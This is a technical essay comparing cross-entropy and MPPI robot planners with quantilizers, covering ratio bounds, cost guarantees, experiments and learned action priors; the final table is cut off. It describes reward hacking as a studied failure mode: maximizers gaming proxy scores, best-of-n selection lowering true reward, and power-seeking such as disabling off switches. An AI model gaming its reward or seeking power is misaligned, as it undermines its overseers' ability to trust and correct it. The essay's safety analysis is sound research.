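# Cross-entropy and path-integral planners compared with quantilizers: which safety guarantees survive

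## How the two planners and the quantilizer choose a plan

The cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) are planning methods for robots and other machines that must act in real time. Each draws many random plans, uses a model to predict how each would turn out, and shifts towards those with the best predicted outcomes. A quantilizer, a design from AI safety research, also ranks options by a predicted score, but then picks one at random from the top fraction of a distribution that people already trust. The random pick limits how much harm the agent can add when the score leaves out something that matters.

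Both planners are widely used. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) lists whole-body robot control and quadrotor navigation among MPPI's applications. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) describes CEM and MPPI as the typical planners for visual world models, which are neural networks that use camera images to predict what an action will lead to.

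### Planning with a model and a proxy score

A *plan* is a sequence of control inputs over a fixed number of future time steps, such as a car's steering and throttle settings for the next two or three seconds. The controller uses a model, either a physics simulator or a trained network, to predict the states a plan would produce. A cost function turns those states into a single number, S. The plan's *proxy score* is −S, so a plan with a lower S has a higher score.

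Controllers of this kind rarely carry out a whole plan. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, describes the usual loop, called model predictive control. The controller observes the current state, computes a plan, applies only the first control input, moves the horizon forward by one step and plans again. This *replanning* lets the controller correct for the model's recent errors.

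Random shooting is the crudest way to find a plan inside this loop. It draws many plans, scores them all and keeps the one with the best score. It works badly when a plan contains many numbers because, as Honda points out, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. CEM and MPPI get more from each batch by using the scores to move the whole sampling distribution, but they still need a lot of samples. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. The planner drew 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, which takes about 4.8 million queries to the vehicle model every second. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), CEM and MPPI each simulate 9,000 plans per decision.

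The proxy score can be wrong because the model is wrong or because the cost function is incomplete. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects examples of both. Simulated swimmers gained free energy from errors in the collision physics, and creatures evolved for walking speed grew long legs and fell over. From here on, *hidden cost* means the real harm that a plan does but the proxy score omits, and it is assumed never to be negative. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find the plans whose scores are most inflated, so it matters how the planner turns scores into a command.

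### The cross-entropy method

Rubinstein developed CEM to estimate the probabilities of rare events by simulation, say those below one in ten thousand (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*). Ordinary simulation needs about ten billion samples to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 1%. CEM instead shifts the sampling distribution in stages until the rare event becomes common, then corrects the estimate for the shift. In the paper's test on a small project-scheduling network, a final run of a million samples gave a relative error of 2%, compared with 60% for ordinary simulation with the same number of samples.

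Among random plans, a very cheap plan is a rare event too, so the same staged shift also serves as an optimiser. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, give the standard version for control:

1. Draw N plans from a Gaussian distribution over whole control sequences.
2. Run each plan through the model and compute its cost.
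3. Keep the cheapest fraction ρ, for example the best 10 of 100. These plans are the *elites*.
4. Refit the Gaussian: set its mean to the average of the elites and its covariance to the covariance of the elites.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new Gaussian. After a fixed number of rounds, take the best elite of the last round and send its first control input.

Walker and colleagues note that some implementations return the mean of the final Gaussian in the last step instead of the best elite. This small engineering choice can lead to very different commands, as the eight-plan example below shows.

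### Model predictive path integral control

MPPI descends from the work of the physicist Bert Kappen. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, identified a class of control problems that one can write as a path integral, a weighted sum over all the paths a system might take. Random sampling can estimate such a sum, and the noise in the system plays the part that temperature plays in physics. Williams and colleagues derived a version from information theory and ran it in a fast replanning loop. Stripped of refinements, one time step goes like this:

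1. Start from the plan left over from the previous time step and add Gaussian noise to it, N times over, to get N plans.
2. Run each plan i through the model and compute its cost $S_i$.
3. Give plan i the weight $w_i = e^{-S_i/\lambda} / \sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}$, so that the weights sum to one.
4. Average the N plans with these weights, time step by time step.
5. Send the first control input of the average. Shift the rest forward and keep it as the starting plan for the next time step.

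The *temperature* λ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on low-cost plans. The lowest-cost plan gets all the weight as λ approaches zero, and every plan gets equal weight as λ grows without limit. Williams and colleagues call the same λ the "inverse temperature". Their full algorithm also smooths the averaged plan and adds a control-cost term to $S_i$, but neither changes the basic method.

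### The quantilizer

The quantilizer answers a different worry, that of a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the highest-scoring option however strange it is. A quantilizer works from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them:

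1. Fix a base distribution P over plans.
2. Rank the plans by proxy score.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the plans collected hold a fraction q of the probability under P.
4. Draw one of those plans at random, in proportion to P, and carry it out.

The quantilizer's distribution is Q(plan) = P(plan)/q for plans in the top fraction and zero for all others, with a small adjustment for a plan that straddles the boundary. Carey describes q as a dial between imitation and optimisation. At q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the best-scoring plan in the base distribution.

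Carey remarks that quantilization was "independently rediscovered" in a model-based planner, citing *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), but the resemblance is looser than Carey suggests. Like a quantilizer, the planner starts from a trusted distribution. It keeps candidate plans close to the actions in its training data, so that the optimiser cannot exploit the model where it is invalid. But it then takes about a hundred gradient steps towards the highest predicted reward, whereas a quantilizer draws a plan at random from a top fraction.

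### The three procedures on the same eight plans

In this example, a small cart is rolling towards a post. Its planner has drawn eight plans, and the table lists the first steering angle of each, with negative angles to the left. To keep the arithmetic exact, we treat these eight plans as the whole base distribution, each with probability 1/8. The costs are invented, and steering nearly straight ahead has a high cost because the cart hits the post.

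| Plan | First steering angle | Cost S | CEM, ρ = 1/4 | MPPI weight, λ = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −32° | 3 | | 8.6% | 0 |
| B | −20° | 1 | elite | 63.3% | 50% |
| C | −11° | 6 | | 0.4% | 0 |
| D | −3° | 9 | | 0.02% | 0 |
| E | +4° | 8 | | 0.06% | 0 |
| F | +12° | 5 | | 1.2% | 0 |
| G | +24° | 2 | elite | 23.3% | 50% |
| H | +33° | 4 | | 3.2% | 0 |

The quantilizer steers −20° or +24°, with even odds. Both angles clear the post.

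CEM keeps the same two plans. If it stops after one round, the cart steers −20° when CEM returns the best elite, or +2°, straight at the post, when it returns the mean of the refitted Gaussian. If it continued, it would draw its next plans from a Gaussian with mean +2° and standard deviation 22°, and the new scores might well shift the mean to one side.

MPPI sends the weighted average, −8.7°. That angle matches none of the eight plans and lies between C and D, which have costs of 6 and 9. A lower temperature helps here. At λ = 0.25 the command is −19.2°, almost plan B, and at λ = 10 it is +0.3°.

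Honda warns of this failure when good plans lie on both sides of an obstacle, and calls it dangerous mode-averaging. The example is designed to show this failure. If all eight plans had passed the post on the left, the averages would have been harmless.

### Density ratio and KL divergence

To compare the procedures on safety, we need a measure of how far each departs from the base distribution. Two measures are common, and we can define both using a coin flip as an example.

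Let the base distribution be a fair coin and let the planner's coin land heads three times in four. The *density ratio* of an outcome is how many times likelier it is under the planner than under the base distribution. For heads it is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and for tails 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A *ratio bound* is a ceiling on the density ratio over all outcomes, and for this coin the lowest possible ceiling is 1.5. If the base coin had two heads and the planner's coin could land tails, no ceiling would exist, since the planner would sometimes produce an outcome that the base never does. (Kroese and colleagues use the same quotient upside down, original over new, under the name likelihood ratio.)

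The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the planner's own distribution:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

For the coin this gives 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13. The result would be zero if the two coins were identical. It is not symmetric, since swapping the coins gives about 0.14.

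The ratio bound measures the worst case and the KL divergence an average, so they can differ on which of two procedures stays closer to the base distribution, as they do on the cart. The quantilizer makes plans B and G four times as likely as the base distribution does, which gives a ratio bound of 4 and a KL divergence of ln 4, about 1.39. An agent that drew one plan at random according to the MPPI weights would have a smaller KL divergence, about 1.05, because it would leave a little probability on all eight plans. But it would have a larger ratio bound, because it would make plan B 5.1 times as likely as the base distribution does.

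The derivations of both planners also use KL divergence. Walker and colleagues derive the CEM refit from an ideal distribution for each round, which is the current sampling distribution cut off above a cost threshold and rescaled to sum to one. In the first round, if the planner samples from the base distribution and the threshold keeps a fraction ρ of it, this is the quantilizer's formula with q = ρ. The ideal distribution of Williams and colleagues is the base distribution multiplied by $e^{-S/\lambda}$ and rescaled, so a plan's weight falls smoothly as its cost rises rather than dropping to zero at a threshold. Both planners then replace the ideal distribution with the Gaussian closest to it in KL divergence (MPPI adjusts only the mean) and send a single command, whereas the quantilizer draws from the cut-off distribution itself.

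A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of its base distribution, ranked by proxy score, causes at most ten times the base distribution's expected harm, even when the proxy score misses that harm. CEM and MPPI also start with a base distribution and a proxy score, and up to a point they follow nearly the same formula. Does the quantilizer's guarantee also apply to them?

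## The guarantee a quantilizer gives and what it assumes

A quantilizer never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. The guaranteed limit on harm follows from this ceiling on the density ratio and depends on no other property of the quantilizer. A robot planner with the same ceiling would therefore have the same limit, however it chose its plans.

### The cost bound

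Let P(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer and h(x) its hidden cost.

No plan exceeds the ceiling of P(x)/q. Plans above the cut-off get exactly P(x)/q, plans below it get zero, and a plan that straddles it gets whatever probability is left over. The straddling plan and those above it together hold at least a fraction q of the base probability, so giving each of them P(x)/q would use up a total of 1 or more. The leftover is therefore at most P(x)/q. On the eight-plan cart, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 gives plans B and G 41.7% each, which is 0.125/0.3, and gives plan A the remaining 16.7%.

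Now average the hidden cost over the quantilizer's choices, writing $E_P[h]$ for the expected hidden cost of a plan drawn from P:

$$E_Q[h] = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,h(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_P[h]$$

The inequality holds plan by plan because h(x) is never negative. It does not involve the proxy score, so it holds for every non-negative hidden cost, including those nobody has thought of. With continuous controls, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.

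Suppose plan B takes the cart over a power cable that the cost function ignores, causing damage equal to 8 units of cost. Under the base distribution, the expected hidden cost is 8/8 = 1. The quantilizer with q = 1/4 picks plan B half the time, so its expected hidden cost is 4, exactly the ceiling. If the cable lay under plan C instead, the quantilizer would never send the cart over it. The bound is tight only when all the hidden cost falls on plans that score well, which is the case to worry about.

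The same bound applies to the probability of a particular disaster if h is 1 for every plan that ends in it and 0 for the rest. If the base distribution causes that disaster once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000 draws.

This bound limits only the average harm, relative to that of the base distribution. A single draw can still be the disastrous plan. The base distribution also has to be fairly safe to begin with, because a limit of ten times its expected harm gives little protection if that harm is large. The bound covers only one decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for them, but a planner that draws again at every time step needs its own analysis.

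A planner satisfies the cost bound for every non-negative hidden cost exactly when it satisfies the ratio bound. To see why the ratio bound is necessary, suppose a distribution R satisfies the cost bound for every such cost. Choose any plan x* and let h be 1 on that plan and 0 elsewhere. The cost bound then becomes R(x*) ≤ P(x*)/q, which is the ratio bound for that plan. A small KL divergence does not guarantee the cost bound. With the cable under plan B, a random draw according to the MPPI weights has an expected hidden cost of 5.1, above the quantilizer's ceiling of 4, even though the MPPI weights have a smaller KL divergence than the quantilizer.

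### Why no other distribution scores higher

Taylor also proved a converse: among all distributions that respect the ceiling P(x)/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. In the cart example with q = 1/4, no plan may have more than 50% of the probability, so the expected score is highest when the two highest-scoring plans get 50% each.

The general proof is short. Let u(x) be the proxy score, M the score at the cut-off and R any rival distribution that respects the ceiling. Q and R both sum to one, so subtracting the constant M from every score leaves the difference between their averages unchanged:

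$$E_Q[u] - E_R[u] = \sum_x \big(Q(x)-R(x)\big)\big(u(x)-M\big)$$

For a plan that scores above M, the quantilizer assigns the maximum probability, P(x)/q, so neither factor is negative. For a plan that scores below M, it assigns zero probability, so neither factor is positive. Plans that score exactly M contribute nothing. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or more, so the rival's expected score cannot exceed the quantilizer's.

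This makes a quantilizer the best choice for someone who assumes the worst about the hidden cost. Let k be the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and let r be a strategy's highest density ratio. An adversary who knows the strategy can put all of the hidden cost on the plan with that ratio, which makes the strategy's expected hidden cost rk. Strategies with the same r therefore have the same worst-case hidden cost, and the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among them. It follows that some quantilizer always has the best guarantee on score minus hidden cost, but this argument does not determine which q to use.

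That depends on how quickly the score improves as q shrinks. The table shows the result for the cart when k = 1. Costs are in the units of S, so lower is better.

| q | Plans kept | Average cost S | Most the hidden cost can average | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 4.75 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 1/2 | B, G, A, H | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | B, G | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1/8 | B | 1 | 8 | 9 |

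Here q = 1/2 gives the best guarantee. If k were 0.1, the bottom row would have the lowest total, 1.8, and the cart should take the best plan. If k were 5, it should copy the base distribution, for a total of 9.75. In practice nobody knows k exactly, so choosing q involves guessing how much unnoticed harm the base distribution does.

### Five properties to track

The two proofs, together with the definition, give five properties that one can look for in any planner:

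1. Cost bound: the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for every non-negative hidden cost.
2. Independence from score error: the factor 1/q stays the same however wrong the proxy score is. It would hold even if the score rewarded harm directly.
3. Optimality: no other distribution with the same ratio bound has a higher expected proxy score.
4. Support: the planner never chooses a plan that the base distribution could not have produced.
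5. Imitation at q = 1: the planner has a setting that returns the base distribution.

The support property follows from the cost bound. If a planner gives any probability to a plan outside the base distribution's support, that plan's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large without raising the base distribution's expected cost, so no finite multiple of the base's expected cost is guaranteed to bound the planner's.

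Carey points out that when a robot's controls vary continuously, every single plan has probability zero under the base distribution, so a rule that always returns one fixed plan has no bound. This includes a rule that maximises a weighted sum of the proxy score and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. Engineers might naturally add such a bonus to a cost function, and it may well work in practice, but it doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee.

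### When the score can also be too pessimistic

The hidden cost h(x) is the amount by which the score overstates a plan's true value, whether the error is in the model or in the cost function. Assuming that h(x) is never negative therefore means assuming that the score never understates a plan's value. But a score can also leave out benefits, and Carey asks what happens in that case.

Carey splits the true value of a plan into its proxy score and an *unscored reward*, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations count as adequate if the unscored reward averages at least −k under the base distribution. The idea is that the people who supplied the demonstrations may forget to include something in the score, but they mostly respect it in their own behaviour.

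If the unscored reward of a plan can never exceed some ceiling b, a version of the guarantee survives. The shortfall below the ceiling, b minus the unscored reward, is a non-negative cost, and it averages at most b + k under the base distribution. By the cost bound it averages at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. Rearranging, the quantilizer's unscored reward averages at least

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

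When b = 0, this is the original result. A positive b weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.1, for example, each unit of possible unscored benefit lowers it by nine units.

Once the ceiling goes, quantilization loses its special position. Carey's results for the three cases are as follows.

| Unscored reward of a plan | Strategy with the best guarantee | Average true value is at least |
|---|---|---|
| never above b | a quantilizer | its average score − k/q − b(1−q)/q |
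| never below −b, no ceiling | imitation or maximisation, whichever figure is higher | base's average score − k, or the top score − b |
| no floor and no ceiling | imitation | base's average score − k |

In the middle case losses are limited and gains are not. A quantilizer that drops some of the demonstrated plans may drop the very ones whose unscored benefits made up for losses elsewhere. In the worst case every plan it keeps carries the full loss b. A maximizer can do no worse than that loss either, and it starts from a higher score. (Carey words the optimality theorem for this case as if no strategy could beat either figure, which would contradict the guarantee for whichever strategy has the higher one. The proof supports a weaker claim, that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of the two, and that is enough.)

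If both losses and gains are unbounded, any strategy other than imitating the base distribution can have an arbitrarily large average loss. Such a strategy must choose some plan more often than the base distribution does and another less often. If the first plan has an enormous loss and the second an enormous gain, sized to cancel under the base distribution, they no longer cancel under the strategy, and its average loss grows with their size.

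The problem also arises with finite values. Suppose half of the demonstrated plans do an unscored good worth 100 and half do an unscored harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 picks only from that half and averages −100. The bound on harm still holds, because the quantilizer only doubles the base distribution's expected harm of 50, but the good that offset that harm is gone. MIRI reports that Taylor also saw this weakness: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

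How much this matters depends on the task. For a cart that has to get past a post, the effects that the cost function doesn't score are mostly damage, and it's hard to think of a steering angle that would do great unscored good. A ceiling near zero seems reasonable there. It is much less reasonable for an agent that manages money or gives medical advice, where ordinary actions can do great good or great harm.

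### What happened when people tried it

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that differs from the true measure of performance. The "RR" in the tasks' names stands for robust reward.

In Mountain Car-RR, a car must climb out of a valley. The true measure is how quickly it reaches the goal, while the proxy rewards it at every time step for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations by playing the game by hand. In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations over about four hours (the paper's per-person counts add up to 3,735). Video Pinball-RR uses the ordinary game score as its proxy. Trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely, so the true measure subtracts a penalty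 for it. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of human play.

For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy the actions in them. The plotted results are for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. For comparison, Carey also trained a network to copy all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy.

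The maximizers all gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers truly performed better than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they mostly failed to improve on plain imitation. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 beat imitation by a wide margin, but larger values of q gave no substantial gain. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

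Pinball is the odd result because it is the only one of the three tasks where the theorem applies. Its unscored part is a pure penalty, so it can't exceed zero. Doing worse than imitation doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the penalty to grow by a factor of 1/q. But the trained networks were probably poor copies of the quantilizer. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score never falls as q decreases, and Carey found no clear trend in pinball. Carey names two sources of error, a finite sample of demonstrations and imperfect copying. Both must have been severe when q was small, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games.

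Quantilization had its clearest success in Hopper-RR, where human players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so selecting by the proxy selected good demonstrations. The players could push each joint only fully one way, fully the other way or not at all. The networks predicted these three options, but the agent applied the average of the prediction instead of drawing an action at random. The average could be a partial push that no player had ever made, so the agent lacked the support property and hence the guarantee.

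*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier, simpler experiment with a clearer result. Its agents moved around a small grid world where one tile reported a falsely high reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on that tile, averaging an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.0085. The quantilizer observed about as much reward but earned far more true reward, although the amount varied a lot between runs. An agent that chose actions with exponential weights, much as MPPI weights plans, did only slightly better than Q-learning.

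More recent experiments have mostly tested best-of-n selection, a relative of the quantilizer in which a system draws n candidates from a trained model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. As n grew, the true reward eventually fell. A softened version, which picks among the n candidates at random with exponential weights, reduced this decline considerably when its temperature was well chosen.

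The closest test on robots is *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The unsteered network completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates per decision, the better settings of soft selection raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. These results support the idea that a planner should not always choose the highest-scoring candidate. They provide little evidence about the cut-off that gives the quantilizer its bound, because soft selection uses exponential weights, which have no fixed ceiling of 1/q.

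### Is a tiny q just a weaker maximizer?

Some critics consider quantilization a failure because the random draw hardly matters when q is very small. They argue that a quantilizer then scores about as well as a maximizer whose plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits. That limit is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, so that a plan that takes n bits to write down has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. The best n-bit plan then fills a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the base distribution by itself, so a quantilizer with q = $2^{-n}$ never picks a plan that scores lower. The quantilizer therefore does at least as well as a maximizer that picks the best n-bit plan.

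For the other direction, suppose a pseudo-random generator produces a list of plans sampled from the base distribution. About one plan in $2^n$ is in the top fraction $2^{-n}$, so a list a few times $2^n$ entries long will almost certainly contain one. At q = 0.01, for example, the chance that 500 entries contain none is below 1%. Specifying that plan's position in the list takes n bits plus a small constant, so a maximizer allowed that many bits of output can match the quantilizer. The critics conclude that quantilization is not enough to ensure safety if limiting a maximizer's output is not enough.

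The argument is correct about scores, and its bit count is the quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution, ln(1/q), in other units. The 1.39 nats in the cart example equal 2 bits. But the argument compares only the two agents' scores, while the guarantee concerns hidden cost. A maximizer with a bit limit may choose any plan with a short description, including many strange ones. For example, "full throttle, hard left, for ever" is much shorter than any recording of a human driver. If the base distribution consists of human driving, that plan has almost no probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by a factor of 1/q at most. The bit-limited maximizer has no such limit unless the short plans happen to be the trusted ones.

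The objection does hold for tiny values of q. At 20 bits, the cost bound allows a million times the base distribution's harm, and a one-in-a-million disaster can become a near certainty. So who is right depends on how rare useful plans are. A quantilizer can find a good enough plan at modest risk if one trusted plan in ten or a hundred qualifies, but if only one in a million does, the guarantee is too weak to be much use.

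### Power-seeking

A second criticism concerns what most of the top-ranked options have in common, since the quantilizer picks among them at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies agents that tend to stay running and keep their options open whatever their goal.

Their introductory example is the video game character Pac-Man, who can go left and die or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them because two of the three outcomes require survival. In general, if the set of outcomes that need power contains n copies of the set of outcomes that don't, then for any assignment of values, at least n times as many of its rearrangements make the agent favour the first set as make it favour the second.

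Turner and Tadepalli prove that this does not depend on maximising. It also holds for agents that minimise their score, accept anything above a threshold, take the best of several random draws or use exponential weights. It holds for quantilizers too, which seems to count against the idea that drawing at random from the top fraction keeps an agent from seizing control.

The proof for quantilizers, however, assumes a base distribution that gives every available option the same probability. When q = 1, the quantilizer's choice doesn't depend on its goal. In the Pac-Man example, it then survives two times in three for every assignment of values, and this tendency comes entirely from the uniform base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to other base distributions, but only to those where each powerful option is at least as likely as each of the other options.

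A base distribution made from human behaviour would often fail that condition for the plans people worry about, such as disabling an off switch. Even random behaviour can fail it. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random does not reach all outcomes equally often, and will probably die early.

Let ε be the base distribution's total probability of harmful power-seeking plans. When the condition fails, the ratio bound still limits the quantilizer's probability of choosing such a plan to at most ε/q, however values are assigned or rearranged. With ε at one in 100,000 and q = 0.01, the limit is one in 1,000. MIRI makes the same point qualitatively, saying that if seizing resources would be bizarre under the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to do it. It applies the same reasoning to an agent that might hand its decisions over to a maximizer.

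It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to real systems, since a count of rearranged goals is not a probability over the goals designers would choose. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what this family of theorems implies about existential risk from AI. For the quantilizer, the more practical difficulty is the size of ε. If the base distribution gives such plans a probability of 1%, then at q = 0.01 the upper limit on their probability is 100%, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

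## Choosing a base distribution that deserves trust

The cost bound limits a planner's harm only relative to the harm its base distribution does, so the guarantee is weak if the base distribution is harmful. People who build CEM and MPPI planners usually choose the base distribution to make the search quick, which doesn't establish that it deserves trust.

### Four candidates

| Base distribution | Who vouches for it | A plan drawn blindly | Density |
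|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around zero | nobody | jitter around "do nothing" | simple formula |
| Gaussian noise around the previous plan | the planner itself | the last answer plus jitter | simple formula |
| Policy cloned from demonstrations | the demonstrators, if the copy is accurate | an attempt at the task, often a clumsy one | easy for discrete actions, hard for many modern networks |
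| Generative model of past action sequences | whoever made the recordings | familiar movement, perhaps with no aim | easy for the model's internal codes, hard for the plans |

How safe noise around zero is depends on what a zero action does. It keeps a robot arm still if the arm's actions are small displacements, but zero steering sends a car off the road if it is entering a bend at speed. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu et al., 2026) describes what such noise does to a simulated four-legged robot. Its eight joints get unrelated commands at every step, which produces "a twitch, not a gait". Twitching on the spot may be safe, but hardly any of those plans walk anywhere, so a quantilizer would need a tiny q to find one that does. The support property doesn't help either, because a Gaussian gives every plan some density.

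MPPI planners usually sample noise around the previous plan, as does *WestWorld* (2026), which presents a world model for several kinds of robot. The density of this base distribution is easy to compute, but the previous plan came from the planner's own earlier search. If that search exploited an error in the model, the exploit is now at the centre of the base distribution, and a ratio bound measured against this base does not stop the planner from repeating it. The problem can grow with each replanning step.

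The other two candidates bring in outside evidence, because they start from recordings of how a person or a tested controller actually behaved. That evidence applies to a network trained on the recordings only as far as the network reproduces the recorded behavior.

A quantilizer can approximate the exact procedure without a density by drawing a few hundred plans from the base, ranking them and picking at random from the top tenth. The density is needed when a planner samples from another distribution, or when an engineer wants to check the ratio bound on a particular plan. This is awkward for diffusion models, a popular kind of generative network that turns random noise into a plan through many small corrections. They are easy to sample from but have no simple formula for the probability of a given plan.

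This problem can be avoided for models that decode a plan from a short random code. Suppose a planner picks codes with a density at most 1/q times that of the code distribution. A decoded plan falls in a given set exactly when its code is one that decodes into that set, so the planner is at most 1/q times as likely as the original model to produce a plan in the set. A ratio bound on the codes therefore also holds for the plans, and the codes usually follow a plain Gaussian.

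### Why a latent action prior keeps the model accurate

The latent action prior of Mishra and colleagues was an early design of this type. They trained a variational autoencoder on ten-step segments of the torques applied to a simulated two-joint arm. Its encoder compressed each segment into a code of eight numbers, and its decoder reconstructed the segment from that code. The decoder also received the preceding torques, so that consecutive segments would join smoothly. To build a plan, the optimiser chose one code per segment and decoded them in order.

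The arm's dynamics model had seen only smooth, random torques in training, so its predictions for anything else were unreliable. When the optimiser worked on the torques directly, it found sharp, discontinuous sequences unlike any in the data. With two simpler dynamics models, it found plans in which the arm passed through the object it should have pushed, or the object moved without being touched. A decoder trained on smooth torques mostly produces smooth torques, so a search over the decoder's input codes rarely reaches plans on which the model is wrong. With this decoder as the prior, the arm's real performance closely matched the prediction.

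The objective does not enforce this protection, since it contains no penalty for an unlikely code. In practice, the search ran for only about a hundred optimiser steps of size 0.01, which can move each number in a code by roughly 1, or one standard deviation of the prior.

Couso Coddou and colleagues have turned the idea into a bound. Their autoencoder compresses four actions at a time into a code they call a skill, and its decoder also sees the robot's current state, so the same skill can mean different movements in different poses. Training pulls the skills towards a standard Gaussian, which is also where CEM starts. Let e be the model's prediction error for a skill, B the largest error possible, T the distribution of skills seen in training at the current state and π₀ the planner's first sampling distribution. Then

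$$E_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; E_{T}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(T \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The model's average error on its first candidates is at most its average error on the training data plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions. Even a KL divergence of only 0.02 adds a tenth of B. Because the bound covers only average error, it can't exclude a rare, large error.

The skill prior combines well with quantilization. Prediction error is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it just as it applies to hidden cost. A quantilizer with the skill prior as its base would have an average one-step error of at most 1/q times that of the first candidates. CEM has no such limit, and Couso Coddou and colleagues note that their bound no longer applies directly once CEM refits its Gaussian.

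In their experiments, planning over skills instead of raw actions raised the average success rate from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away. On a maze task for the four-legged robot, with goals two cells away, it rose from 0.4% to 38%. The gains vanished when they trained the autoencoder without the term that pulls skills towards the Gaussian. On one navigation task, taking the best of the first batch of skills succeeded 94% of the time, while CEM, which searched over the same skills for several rounds, succeeded 69% of the time. This is only one task, but you would expect this result if refinement leads the search to places where the model is unreliable.

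An accurate model removes only one source of hidden cost. If the recorded robot often knocked over cups and the cost function ignores cups, the planner will still choose a plan that knocks one over, even though the model correctly predicts the fall.

### Learned priors in CEM and MPPI

Several groups supplied CEM with a learned action prior in late 2026. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) tested theirs on a real robot arm with four pick-and-place tasks. They fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on ten demonstrations per task. The action sequence π₀ proposes becomes the mean of CEM's first Gaussian. A video model supplies images of the task's intermediate stages, and CEM searches for actions that lead to the next image.

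In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, Man, Chen and Guo (2026) mix the two sources instead. In every round of CEM, 20% of the candidates come from a diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories, and the rest come from CEM's Gaussian. The best candidates overall then determine the next Gaussian.

In *Rethinking Actions*, Yang, Ai and colleagues (2026) use the current image, the goal image and up to 32 of the robot's most recent actions to predict how an expert would continue. CEM starts with this prediction as its mean and the typical step-to-step change in the expert's actions as its spread. It then scores 300 plans in each of 30 rounds.

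| Test | Prior alone | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, four real tasks | 13.8% | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten simulated tabletop tasks | 38.0% | 22.0% | 60.0% |
| Man and colleagues, pushing a T-shaped block | 25.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
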